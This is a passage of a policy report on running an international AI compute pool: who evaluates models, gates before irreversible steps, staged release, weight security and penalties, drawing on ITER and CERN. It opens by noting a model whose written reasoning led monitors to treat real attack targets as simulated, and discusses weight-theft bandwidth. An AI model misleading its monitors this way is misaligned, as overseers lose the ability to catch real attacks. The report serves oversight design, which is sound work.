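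The monitoring should examine what the model does rather than rely on its explanations. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also cautions against relying only on instructions or the model's own safeguards, and recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

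Isolation makes tests less realistic. A real attacker can search the web, so a model tested without web access may look weaker than it is. Evaluators can build an imitation internet inside the test area, but a convincing one is expensive. There is also a risk of confusion, since Anthropic's research model mistook the real internet for an imitation. The pool should accept some loss of realism and allow for it in the safety margin.

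### Who should do the testing

Members can let users test their own models, give the facility its own team, or ask one national institute to test for everyone.

| | Users test themselves | Facility's own team | One national institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest for the pool, but every user has to build tests | One team and one test area for all | Low if the institute already exists; its government may want payment or influence |
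| Skill | Good at large companies, poor at most universities and start-ups | Has to recruit scarce specialists | Probably the best, with access to secret intelligence |
| Secrecy | Nobody else sees the model | Weights stay on site, but staff see rivals' work | One country learns about the others' models |
| Main weakness | Users gain from a good result | May feel pressure from an operator that wants satisfied users | May go easy on its own country's companies |

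Large developers already test their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies whose published policies include commitments to evaluate their models. These developers know their models best, but Anthropic's experience shows that even a well-staffed company can overlook a serious problem, and most of the pool's users would not have comparable staff.

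National institutes have the strongest record of testing models for dangerous capabilities. AISI said in 2024 that state evaluators also have the advantage of being able to use secret information about national security threats. However, much of their access to models depends on developers' goodwill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House's framework for testing models' hacking abilities, completed in August 2026, is voluntary. The pool could make testing a condition of using its computers.

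Dividing the work among several testers would suit the pool best. Users would write the forecast and run basic tests. The safety authority would employ a team to run the checkpoint and full tests, so that the operator could not set the team's pay or deadlines. For the largest runs, a national institute from a country other than the user's would join the full test and repeat some of the team's work. The institute's staff would come to the facility, and the user could object to a named evaluator with ties to a competitor. This costs more than relying on one tester, but it makes a mistake or favour by any one of them more likely to be discovered.

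Members also have to decide whether to accept one another's test results. If they don't, a company that wants to offer its model in all six countries might face six tests, each requiring access to its secrets. The groundwork for mutual recognition already exists. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, which completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. In 2025, the network ran a joint test of AI agents covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. AISI and CAISI have also jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

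Joint exercises show that institutes can work together, but not that a pass from one institute means the same as a pass from another. Two competent teams can reach different results because one gave the model more computing power. Members should recognise a result only if it applies to the same model weights, the testing used at least a minimum amount of computing power and staff time, and the result is less than six months old. The testing institute should also hand over its full records so that another member can check them without repeating the tests. Each government could still forbid the model on its own territory, but it would have to explain why the shared evidence was not enough.

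### How many evaluations the pool could support

Suppose the safety authority employs 30 evaluators, about as many as the technical researchers AISI (2024) had in its first year. At the €500,000 a person that Juijn and colleagues assumed for their European facility, the team would cost €15 million a year. At 1,600 hours each, the evaluators would work 48,000 hours a year. They should spend about half of that time building new tests and maintaining the isolated area, which leaves 24,000 hours for evaluations. The figures below are assumptions for one run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

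| Work | Staff | Staff hours | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the forecast | 1 person for 5 days | 40 | Negligible |
| Three checkpoint tests | 2 people for 3 days each time | 144 | 108,000 |
| Full test | 6 people for 20 days | 960 | 672,000 |
| Release test | 4 people for 5 days | 160 | 60,000 |
| Repeating 1% of the training to verify it | 1 person for 2 days | 16 | 69,000 |
| Total | | 1,320 | 909,000 |

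The staff could handle about 18 such runs a year (24,000 ÷ 1,320). The 30 million machine hours reserved for evaluators and safety research would be enough for 33. Skilled staff are therefore the tighter limit, and 18 runs would leave almost half of the reserved hours for research.

Even 18 may be optimistic. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI tested over 30 models in two years, or roughly 15 a year, though the institute also does a lot of other research. Smaller projects need the same people. If testing a tier 3 model takes three evaluators two weeks, every five or six such tests displace one large run.

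If the members used all their hours for runs of this size, they could complete 39 a year. Testing those runs would take about 65 evaluators and 35 million accelerator-hours, which is more than the whole reserve. If the members used half their hours for such runs, they would complete about 19, and the team of 30 evaluators could almost keep up.

With 15 people testing on an average day, the team can carry out only two full tests at once. If three models finished training in the same week, the third would wait up to four weeks, and its developer would press for a shorter test. The operator can avoid most of these queues by scheduling large training runs so that their expected end dates are at least two weeks apart.

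## Deciding who may stop a run or hold back a model

Finding that a model is dangerous protects people only if someone has the power to act on the finding. ITER and CERN both had to decide who could stop their work. ITER accepted an outside regulator that can refuse permission, while CERN writes its own safety rules, which its two host states review.

### How the French regulator stopped ITER

ITER has to obey French law on nuclear safety and licensing (ITER, *Rules and regulations*), so the French regulator, ASNR (formerly ASN), can stop work that seven parties pay for. It does so through hold points, which are steps that ITER may not take without the regulator's approval. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) describes these as a normal part of licensing. France approved ITER's design in 2012, and at each later stage the project has to show that what it has built matches that design.

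In November 2013 ASN set a hold point before assembly of the reactor's core and listed the evidence it would require. At this step ITER would weld together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place. Engineers consider such a weld irreversible. ITER applied for approval on 1 February 2021, and almost a year later ASN (2022) replied that assembly could not begin.

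ITER's radiation maps did not show that it could limit people's exposure. It had not finished designing the shielding, whose weight affects the concrete slab under the reactor. Its model of the building left out recent design changes and the fact that the slab had come away from some of its earthquake bearings. The two vessel sections also had the wrong dimensions, so the regulator, ASN, could not be sure that the planned welding methods would work. ASN told ITER that a new application should contain a final design and a complete set of safety demonstrations. It recommended a thorough design review first, preferably with outsiders, and urged ITER not to do anything to the faulty sections that would be hard to reverse.

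ITER carried on with work it could undo. Engineers placed the first section in the reactor pit in May 2022 without welding it to another, and took it out in 2023 for repairs, as ASN later reported. According to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, the Director-General said that faulty piping on a heat shield meant the section had to be removed. ASN's letter had not mentioned that piping. ITER might have found the fault before welding even without the gate, because the second section was months from being ready. Even so, a gate before an irreversible step can protect a project from faults that neither the builder nor the regulator has noticed.

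At the end of 2025, ITER still needed approval to assemble the vessel and planned to apply in 2026. ASNR reports that ITER has struggled to write a conclusive safety case for the project's whole lifetime. ITER proposes to write one in stages, using what it learns in each phase to justify the next. An AI facility could do the same by approving each larger training run on the evidence from the previous one.

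The regulator has also changed rules that did not suit the new technology. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 it exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from pressure equipment requirements that came from ordinary nuclear power stations. ASNR (2026) gave ITER 12 months to list the safety requirements that will apply to the vessel instead.

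### CERN and its two hosts

CERN's site crosses the border between France and Switzerland, and the two countries used to supervise its radiation safety under separate agreements. CERN wanted a single framework because its machines work as one system. The three parties signed one in November 2010, the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010).

Under this agreement CERN writes the rules, and the French and Swiss authorities confirm in writing that the rules protect people as well as national law would. The three meet at least twice a year. Officials from the host states visit the site, and CERN must answer their observations and report significant incidents without delay. Both governments may still take measures for their own security, including asking CERN to suspend its facilities.

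CERN's other member states have no seat at these meetings. An AI facility could copy that arrangement for its building and power supply, but not for decisions about models.

### CERN as judge of its own collider

Radiation rules did not cover the fear that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's management asked five physicists to review the danger before the machine started in 2008. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) found no danger from the collisions.

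Ellis and colleagues argued mainly from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider produces. Since the Earth formed, they have caused about 100,000 times as many such collisions as the collider's whole research programme would, and the planet still exists. The comparison is imperfect because black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the collider might stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore also considered very dense stars, which still exist even though they would have trapped the fast black holes too.

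Four of the five physicists worked in CERN's theory division. Johnson (2017), a legal scholar, argues in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that neutral experts would have been hard to find, because about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN and the rest know them. He quotes Ellis calling such safety reviews a "foregone conclusion" in 2010. He also quotes a CERN executive who said that officials had been told to describe the probability as zero rather than very small.

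CERN could reply that outsiders had checked the work. The president of its council asked the Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 external scientists, for an independent opinion. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the report in detail, and according to CERN the full committee unanimously endorsed their findings. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* stressed that the black-hole argument used observed facts and established theory. Ellis's remark also has an innocent explanation, since he thought the cosmic-ray argument had already dealt with each new worry. These replies largely answer the complaint that CERN's employees judged their own machine, but they do less to answer Johnson's point about a close profession, because the reviewers were also physicists and advised CERN on its research.

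A separate criticism concerns probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

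Physicists have made mistakes in assessing the safety of colliders. One American collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety argument. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that a team assessing the same machine described a risk of less than one in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". The team changed the figure to one in 50,000 after a critic pointed out problems with the analysis.

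Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, because nobody knows of a way in which a pencil could destroy the world, so refusing to drop it is no safer. They also praise the 2008 work on black holes for using several arguments, so that if one failed, the others would still offer protection. They still recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to prove the danger real.

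The closest AI equivalent to CERN's cosmic-ray evidence is experience with models that are already public. If people have been able to download an equally capable model for a year and nobody has done serious harm with it, releasing another probably adds little danger. This evidence is weaker than CERN's because criminals may need time to learn how to use a model, and investigators may not notice when they use it.

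An evaluation report can also be wrong. Suppose the pool's evaluators estimate a one in 100,000 chance that a release leads to disaster, but one report in 50 contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. Mistakes then add 1/50 × 1/1,000, or two in 100,000, twice the risk the evaluators calculated. A second team that caught nine in ten of the mistakes would reduce this added risk to 0.2 in 100,000. For the largest models, checking the first evaluation may therefore do more good than refining it.

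### Choosing the safety authority

The members could give any of four bodies the power to stop a run or hold back a model: the operator's own safety office, the host state's regulator, an outside testing institute or a panel they appoint together.

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Speed | Legitimacy with members that do not host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's safety office | Weak, because its managers want runs to finish | Knows the machines well; may lack specialists in weapons or biology | Can stop a run in minutes | Moderate, if its staff come from all members |
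| Host state's regulator | Strong towards the operator, weaker towards its own government | High for buildings and power; few countries have much expertise in AI | Often months | Low for decisions about models |
| Outside institute | Good, unless it is testing its own country's companies | Probably the highest | Days or weeks | Depends on which government runs it |
| Panel named by members | Good if members cannot instruct or dismiss it | Depends on the appointments | Weeks, unless it has staff on duty | High |

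A safety office is the obvious choice to stop a run in an emergency, because its staff can see what is running and switch it off. But it is poorly placed to decide whether a nearly finished model worth millions may leave the facility, because to hold the model back, the head of the office would have to go against the director who sets its budget.

The ITER case shows that a host's regulator can refuse a powerful international project, but ASN had long experience with nuclear plants and was backed by law. It also took almost a year to answer, and a model held that long might be obsolete by the time it was released. Members outside the host state would have another reason to distrust the regulator if its government also wanted to help a national AI company.

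Institutes can work much faster. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, released the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking ability, as described in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes could only publish their findings, because they had no power to delay the release.

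A panel would suit the example pool best, provided it has its own staff. The six members could appoint five experts for a single six-year term, by the same majority they need to weaken a safety rule. The experts could not take instructions from any government, and the council would set their budget several years ahead so that it could not punish them for an unwelcome decision. The facility's evaluators would work for the panel. Some of the five experts should come from fields outside AI, such as public health, computer security or reactor regulation, to avoid the problem Johnson describes.

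The other candidates would keep narrower roles. The operator's safety office and the panel's duty officer could each pause any run immediately, but only the panel could open a gate. The host's regulator would deal only with the building and its power supply, and outside institutes would only give second opinions.

Some governments will dislike letting five unelected people block a model that taxpayers paid for. The council can address this by writing the thresholds itself, so that the panel would decide only whether a particular model meets them. If ministers thought a threshold too strict, they could change it for future models by a recorded vote, but they could not exempt a model already awaiting a decision. A user who thought the panel had misread the rules could appeal.

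### Writing a gate

A vague gate, such as "no unacceptable risk", leaves the panel to decide what the rule means when it is under the most pressure. A usable gate has five parts. The example below is for a company in B that has trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to publish the weights.

| Part of the gate | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Full test of the final weights by the facility's evaluators, including attempts to restore any ability the company has removed; a second opinion from an institute outside B |
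| Threshold | A score on the council's hacking test no higher than that of the strongest open-weight model available when the panel approved the run; no significant help to novices in biological laboratory work |
| Default | Closed until all the evidence is in |
| Time limit | A written decision within ten working days of the last result |
| Reopening | A list of accepted mitigations, and a repeat of every test the model failed |

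Members should set the threshold before anyone sees the model's scores. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It therefore removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used later in training, but kept general programming skills.

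Moonshot measured the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills on its own test, in which a model must find and exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, while a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 scored 33.3 per cent on the same test, and that V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival developer DeepSeek, scored 85.7 per cent.

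The mitigation therefore reduced the number of successful attacks by about a tenth. Whether that is enough depends on which score is used as the threshold. Against DeepSeek's score, the version without the cuts fails by 4.8 points and the released one passes by 4.7. Against Kimi K3's score, both fail badly. Against the score of the best closed models, which Moonshot says are still ahead of its released model, even the version without the cuts might pass. A developer that picks the threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the result it wants.

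The threshold should also have no tolerance. If a rule allowed each new open model to score two points more than the last, ten releases could raise the level by 20 points.

Evidence will sometimes be missing because a test broke down or the company refused access. An irreversible step, such as publishing weights, should then stay on hold, as happened at ITER. The default can be more lenient for a reversible step. If a checkpoint test is late, for example, training can continue for a few days while evaluators finish, since nobody outside the facility can use the model yet.

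Because the gate stays closed by default, the panel could block a model by doing nothing. The time limit is meant to prevent this. If the panel misses its deadline, the gate should stay closed, but the panel should have to explain the delay to the council within five days and set a new deadline. It could also bring in evaluators from another institute at its own expense.

The conditions for reopening should reflect how much time and computing each mitigation requires. Adding a filter to an online service may take days. Removing dangerous material from the data after training has finished may mean repeating the entire run, which would take another 34 days and 6.9 million accelerator-hours. If evaluators found the problem at the first checkpoint, a third of the way through, the company would lose only 2.3 million hours. It could lose less if the ability came from a late stage of training. Moonshot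 built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so a developer that had worked this way could return to the older model and repeat only the later training.

A company should not be able to lift a hold on its model with only its own test score. The facility's evaluators would have to repeat the test and measure how quickly further training restored the ability the mitigation had suppressed. If the ability came back after a few hundred accelerator-hours, the mitigation would be useful for a model offered as an online service but would give almost no protection once the weights were published.

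### Letting two members pause a run

The members may also want their own power to intervene, in case the panel is slow or they have secret intelligence they cannot share with it. One possible rule would let any two members pause a run and require a two-thirds vote to resume it. The rule's effect would depend on how they count the two-thirds.

If each of the six members of the example pool has one vote, no pair can keep the run paused for longer than it takes to hold a vote, because the other four can always restart it. If votes are weighted by contribution, a pair that pays more than a third of the budget can keep the run paused for as long as it likes. Eight of the 15 possible pairs can do this: A with any other member, and B with C, D or E.

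| Votes needed to resume | Pairs that can keep the run paused | Can D, E and F, with 25% of the cost, keep it paused? |
|---|---|---|
| Four of six states | None of 15 | Yes |
| Two-thirds of contributions | 8 of 15 | No, because A, B and C have 75% |
| Both | 8 of 15 | Yes |

Votes on resuming a paused run can be counted by state, which protects small members, or by contribution, which protects large ones. Requiring a majority under both counts makes it hardest to resume. That would be the safest choice if members paused only dangerous runs, but they may also want to slow down a competitor.

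Whether a member can vote on a run in which it has an interest can decide whether the run resumes. Suppose the run belongs to B's company and B has to abstain. A two-thirds majority of the five remaining states is four, so if E and F paused the run, A, C and D could not restart it. A sensible rule against conflicts of interest would thus let two members that pay 15 per cent of the budget stop the company's run indefinitely. The members could avoid this by requiring only three of the remaining five to agree.

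Pauses also cost money. If the run uses 10,000 chips, a five-day pause takes away about a million accelerator-hours, or 15 per cent of what the run needs, although other users could borrow some of the chips. Members should therefore have to give the panel a reason, in confidence if necessary, and should not be able to pause the same run twice on the same evidence. The pause could end after ten working days unless the panel confirmed the danger. If it did, the members should not be able to vote to restart the run until the company had met the conditions for reopening.

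Pausing a training run is fairly safe because the operator can save the weights and continue later. Switching off a finished model may not be safe if hospitals or emergency services depend on it, so the operator should keep an earlier, approved version ready to take over.

### Releasing a model in stages

Publicly funded facilities have good reasons to publish their models. Taxpayers paid for them, scientists can examine them freely, and a country that has its own copy need not fear being cut off, as happened with Fable 5. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that few people look after.

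The argument against publishing a model is that its developer can then no longer recall it, watch how people use it or repair a weak safeguard. Even governments whose companies publish powerful models have begun to set limits. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne.

A facility has options between publishing a model and withholding it completely. In the example pool, a large model could go through the following stages, though some models would never reach the last one.

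| Stage | Who can use the model | What the facility can still do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | Evaluators, on isolated machines | Change, retrain or delete the model | The model passes the full test |
| Restricted access | Verified users, who send requests to the facility's machines | Suspend one user; read logs of misuse; withdraw the model | 60 days without serious misuse |
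| Public service | Anyone, with safeguards | Improve the safeguards; withdraw the model | 90 more days, and the gate for publishing weights |
| Open weights | Anyone, on any machine | Almost nothing | – |

Moonshot used a short version of this sequence. It offered K3.1 Pro online on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. Testers can learn something in 12 days, as they did with Kimi K3, but criminals may need longer to find out what a model is good for. The 150 days in the table are a guess at a better balance. Waiting that long would frustrate scientists, but they could get deeper access in the meantime by working at the facility.

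Even with restricted access, a user may copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The operator should limit how many answers each user can collect and look for requests that seem designed to copy a particular ability.

The facility's grants should not require researchers to release more than the panel allows. They could require researchers to publish methods, test results and data by default, but model weights only after the panel has agreed. The panel should also be able to keep a method secret, because detailed instructions for building a dangerous model are almost as useful as the model itself.

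### Keeping weights that members hold back

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy* argues that concentrating AI research in a dedicated facility makes strict security and tiered access possible. That is true, but concentration also lets thieves target several valuable models in one place. Level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale is a reasonable minimum for a model that the panel holds back because it could help attackers, since foreign intelligence services would be among the likely thieves. If the model is far ahead of anything public, members should aim for level 5.

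The operator should know every device that holds a copy of the model's weights, keep as few copies as possible, and encrypt them. Nobody should be able to access the weights alone, and staff with access should go through background checks. Each year, an outside team should test these protections by trying to steal a harmless model of the same size.

Slow connections also make theft harder, because large models are large files. A model with three trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K3, takes up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy it in under seven hours over a link of one gigabit per second. If the isolated area could send out only ten megabits per second, the copying would take about four weeks, and staff would have a good chance of noticing. Network limits can't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so guards also have to control what people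 carry in and out.

The host state poses a particular risk because its police can enter the building and seize the disks. To prevent the host from reading them, the members could divide the encryption key into six parts, with any four enough to unlock the weights. This protects a stored model much better than a running one, since the chips need the weights in readable form while they work. Once the panel has held back a model, it should therefore run that model only for evaluations and approved safety research, with observers present from at least two members other than the host.

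Members also have to decide how long to keep such a model. Deleting it is safest but destroys the company's investment and a model that safety researchers could usefully study. The panel could review each model every six months and release it if equally capable open models had since appeared. If the owner did not want to pay for storage, the panel would delete the weights and the copies saved during training, because those copies may be nearly as capable.

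Even perfect custody of the weights would not stop a determined company from starting again elsewhere. The company knows its own data and methods. Renting 6.9 million accelerator-hours from a commercial provider would cost it about $14 million, at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Holding back the weights might gain only a few months. The panel should use that time to warn the member governments, which may be able to stop a second run under their own laws, and to tell the people who defend hospitals and power grids what kind of attack to expect.

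## Punishing breaches, settling disputes and leaving

An order to stop a run or hold back a model works only if the recipient would lose more by ignoring it than by obeying it. A company may obey for fear of losing its model, and an operator for fear of losing its contract, but a government that pays a quarter of the budget is harder to threaten. The founders of CERN and ITER gave themselves few ways to put pressure on a member government.

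### Penalties for users

Many breaches will be mistakes, so the example pool needs mild penalties as well as severe ones. It could use the following scale.

| Breach | Penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up reports a new owner three weeks late | Written warning, and ten days to correct the record | Operator |
| A group uses climate-modelling hours to train a harmless translation model | Suspension for up to three months; loss of the remaining hours | Operator |
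| A team secretly adds data on pathogens | End of the run; loss of the weights; a ban of two to five years | Safety authority |
| A front company copies another user's weights | Permanent ban; referral to prosecutors | Safety authority, then the prosecutors |

The penalty should depend on the danger and on whether the user meant to deceive, rather than on the number of accelerator-hours used. A fine-tuning run of 350 accelerator-hours, like the one for Tülu, could make an open model dangerous, but at $2 an hour, a fine equal to the value of that time would be only $700. Losing the model would hurt the user far more, and the facility can impose that loss because the weights stay on its machines until the safety authority releases them. But the weights usually belong to the user, so the contract has to let the authority withhold or delete them. Because deletion is permanent, the authority should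 wait until any appeal is over before deleting the weights.

Owners can evade a ban on their company by founding a new one, so the operator should record the ban against the beneficial owners and the people who planned the breach. Junior staff need some protection, since a doctoral student who followed a supervisor's instructions may not have known that the run lacked approval.

CSC, the Finnish centre, requires its users and staff to report illegal research and other breaches. The pool could also reduce the penalty for people who report their own breaches, since they otherwise have a good reason to keep quiet. For example, a group that finds forbidden data in its own training set and reports it within two days might lose the training run but avoid a suspension.

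Prosecutors can act only if the conduct is a crime in their country. Copying a rival's weights probably breaks existing laws, but lying about the purpose of a training run may not. The treaty should require members to make serious false declarations a crime. Members should also settle who investigates first when the company is in country D, the operator is based in country A and the machines are in country C.

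### Auditing and replacing the operator

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), a template contract for its mid-range supercomputers, sets out penalties for the institution that runs a machine. EuroHPC can audit the operator and visit the site with seven days' notice. If it finds a breach, it sends a formal notice, and the operator has ten days to answer. If the operator doesn't answer, EuroHPC sends a second notice with another ten-day deadline. Before cutting payments, EuroHPC must announce its plans and allow ten more days for comments.

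For serious or repeated delays, EuroHPC can also claim hourly damages of 20 per cent of the cost of a computing hour, up to €1 million a year. The operator's total liability cannot exceed the machine's remaining value unless the operator was grossly negligent, deliberately broke the rules or caused an outsider to sue EuroHPC.

As a last resort, EuroHPC can end the contract and replace the operator if the operator does not remedy a serious breach within 60 days of written notice. The operator must then help transfer the machine to a new host, usually without extra payment, and cover the cost of choosing its successor.

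These terms suit outages and missing reports, but they are too slow for a dangerous training run. An operator could finish a 34-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP within the 60 days, and seven days' notice of a visit would give it time to remove evidence. The pool's safety authority therefore needs the right to enter without notice and stop a run immediately, with any dispute about money settled afterwards.

The damages would also be too small. At $2 an hour, the pool's 300 million hours are worth $600 million a year, and €1 million is about 0.2 per cent of that. EuroHPC's performance targets could also discourage safety stops, because they require the machine to be available more than 97 per cent of the time after the first three months, and users to consume over 75 per cent of the available core-hours each month. The pool should exclude safety stops from such figures, so that an operator does not look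 worse for pausing a suspicious run.

Moving 40,000 chips to punish an operator would disrupt every user. If the pool owns the chips and holds the building's lease, it can replace the operator without moving them. A second company could rehearse the takeover once a year.

### What CERN and ITER can do to a member

CERN's convention provides only two penalties for a member state. A state that falls too far behind with its payments loses its vote, although two-thirds of all members can let it keep voting if the failure was beyond its control. Two-thirds of all members can also expel a state that fails to fulfil its obligations.

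The ITER Agreement, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, contains neither penalty. To add expulsion, the members would have to recommend an amendment unanimously and then all ratify it, including the state the others wanted to expel.

ITER has had many late contributions. The ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) records that Europe delivered the first of its five vacuum vessel sections only in October 2024, although the old schedule had a first test in 2025. Europe would be difficult to punish even if the treaty allowed it, because it is the host and largest contributor. The other members can ask for talks and mediation, and they can hold a state that leaves to its share of the construction cost.

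### Russia at CERN and ITER

Russia was an observer at CERN rather than a member, which made it easier to remove. CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ending scientific cooperation took much longer. According to CERN (2023), its cooperation agreements normally last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. In December 2023 the council decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. Cooperation with Belarus ended in June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November, 33 months after the invasion.

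Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes the effects of CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russia. Before the war, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN. The decision applied to institutions rather than nationalities, so about 90 people stayed by finding posts in Europe or the United States. Around 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for the experiments and equipment worth 50 million francs.

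CERN also made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, an international organisation with its own agreement. Existing joint work continues, but no new projects can start. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments, objects that the institute collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions. Almost 80 per cent of the institute's budget comes from Russia. Supporters value it as a remaining channel of communication. If an AI pool suspended a country, that country's laboratories might regain access through an international body in the same way, so the operator should check who funds and controls such a body before giving it machine time.

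Fixed terms let CERN end cooperation without having to prove a breach. An AI pool could limit its agreements with outside partners to one year and require a council vote to renew them, so that cooperation would end if the council did nothing. The pool would have to cut off access to a dangerous model the day an agreement ended, whereas CERN could give a student an extra year with particle data without endangering anyone.

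ITER has kept Russia as a full member. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, a question to the European Commission, MEP Teodorescu Måwe (2025) wrote that excluding one party was impossible in practice without endangering the whole project. Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* reports that the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed that Russia could not be excluded. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that ITER's rules do not permit expulsion.

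General treaty law does allow the other parties, if they all agree, to end a treaty with a state that has seriously breached it. But the war is not a breach of the ITER Agreement, and Russia has kept paying. By the end of 2024 Russia had contributed €475 million in cash, and the other five non-European members had each contributed between €441 million and €581 million (ITER Organization, 2025). Cooperation has even grown. In June 2026 ITER signed an agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute on joint research and training young scientists, the ITER Organization reports. The next month Russia's science minister toured the site, where Russian parts include one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets, according to the ITER Organization's *Member visit* (2026).

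Lapenko (2026) argues in *The unpeaceful atom* that Russia has strengthened its role as a supplier of critical parts since the invasion of Ukraine. The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* calls for strict enforcement of EU sanctions, including limits on buying components. *Moscow "assures us of their full support", says nuclear fusion project*, from Research Professional News, reports that ITER disputes a suggestion by the EU's auditors that Russia's involvement will cause delays and raise costs. Depending on Russia is a risk for ITER, but expelling a supplier of specialised parts could cause the same delays sooner. An AI facility would avoid part of this problem by paying for its chips in cash.

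### Why machine time is the better penalty

Expulsion hurts the remaining members too. If A were expelled from the example pool, the other five would have to pay 43 per cent more to keep the budget the same. Inspectors would lose their right to visit A's laboratories, and A would have no further reason to follow the rules.

The vote to expel A could also fail. Under CERN's rule, four of the six members could expel A. If the pool instead required the support of members paying two-thirds of contributions, the other five would all have to agree, because together they pay only 70 per cent. Even F, which pays 5 per cent, could block the expulsion by abstaining. The treaty should therefore exclude the accused member from the vote and its contribution from the total.

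Withholding machine time avoids most of these difficulties. The operator controls the chips, so it does not have to collect a fine from a government or wait for a court. The penalty can be small at first, and the members can lift it quickly. Under the formula that divides 35 per cent of the hours equally, B receives 59.6 million hours a year. If the operator withheld a tenth of them for three months, B would lose 1.5 million hours, worth about $3 million. A full year's hours are worth about $119 million.

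Withholding benefits as a punishment works better in a computing pool than at CERN or ITER, because an operator can divide computing time much more precisely. Scientists from many countries share each large experiment at CERN, so it would be hard to withhold the results from one country's government without harming the others. ITER has no working reactor yet, so it has no research time to withhold.

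The rule still needs safeguards. Withheld hours should go to the evaluators' reserve, because the other members would gain from finding a rival guilty if they received the hours themselves. The operator should first take hours that the member has not yet granted, so that a hospital's project does not stop because of a ministry's breach. The safety authority could withhold up to a tenth of a member's hours for three months. Anything more would need votes from three of the other five members.

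The reduction could be automatic for unpaid contributions. If E paid half its dues, it would receive half its hours. The council could make an exception after a natural disaster, as CERN's council can for voting rights.

These penalties work only on a member that still wants computing time. A government that already has the model it wanted may not care about losing next year's hours, so the penalties cannot replace the gates that keep model weights inside the facility.

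### Where members can take a dispute

CERN, ITER and EuroHPC send disputes to different places.

| | CERN Convention | ITER Agreement | EuroHPC hosting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a dispute | Member states, against one another | Members, or the organisation itself | EuroHPC and the operator |
| First step | The council's good offices, meaning its help in reaching a settlement | Consultation, then mediation by the council's chair | An attempt at a friendly settlement |
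| If that fails | The International Court of Justice, unless the states agree on another method | Arbitration or another procedure, but only if the parties agree | The EU's General Court, with appeal to the Court of Justice |
| Time limit | None | Mediation meeting within 30 days of a request, ending within 60 more | None for the courts |
| Can one side force a binding decision? | Yes | No | Yes |

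CERN's procedure would not cover some disputes that could arise in an AI pool. Only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice, so the court could not hear a dispute involving the European Union if it were a member in its own right. CERN's clause also covers only disputes between member states about the convention, so a company could not use it to challenge the operator's decision to stop its run.

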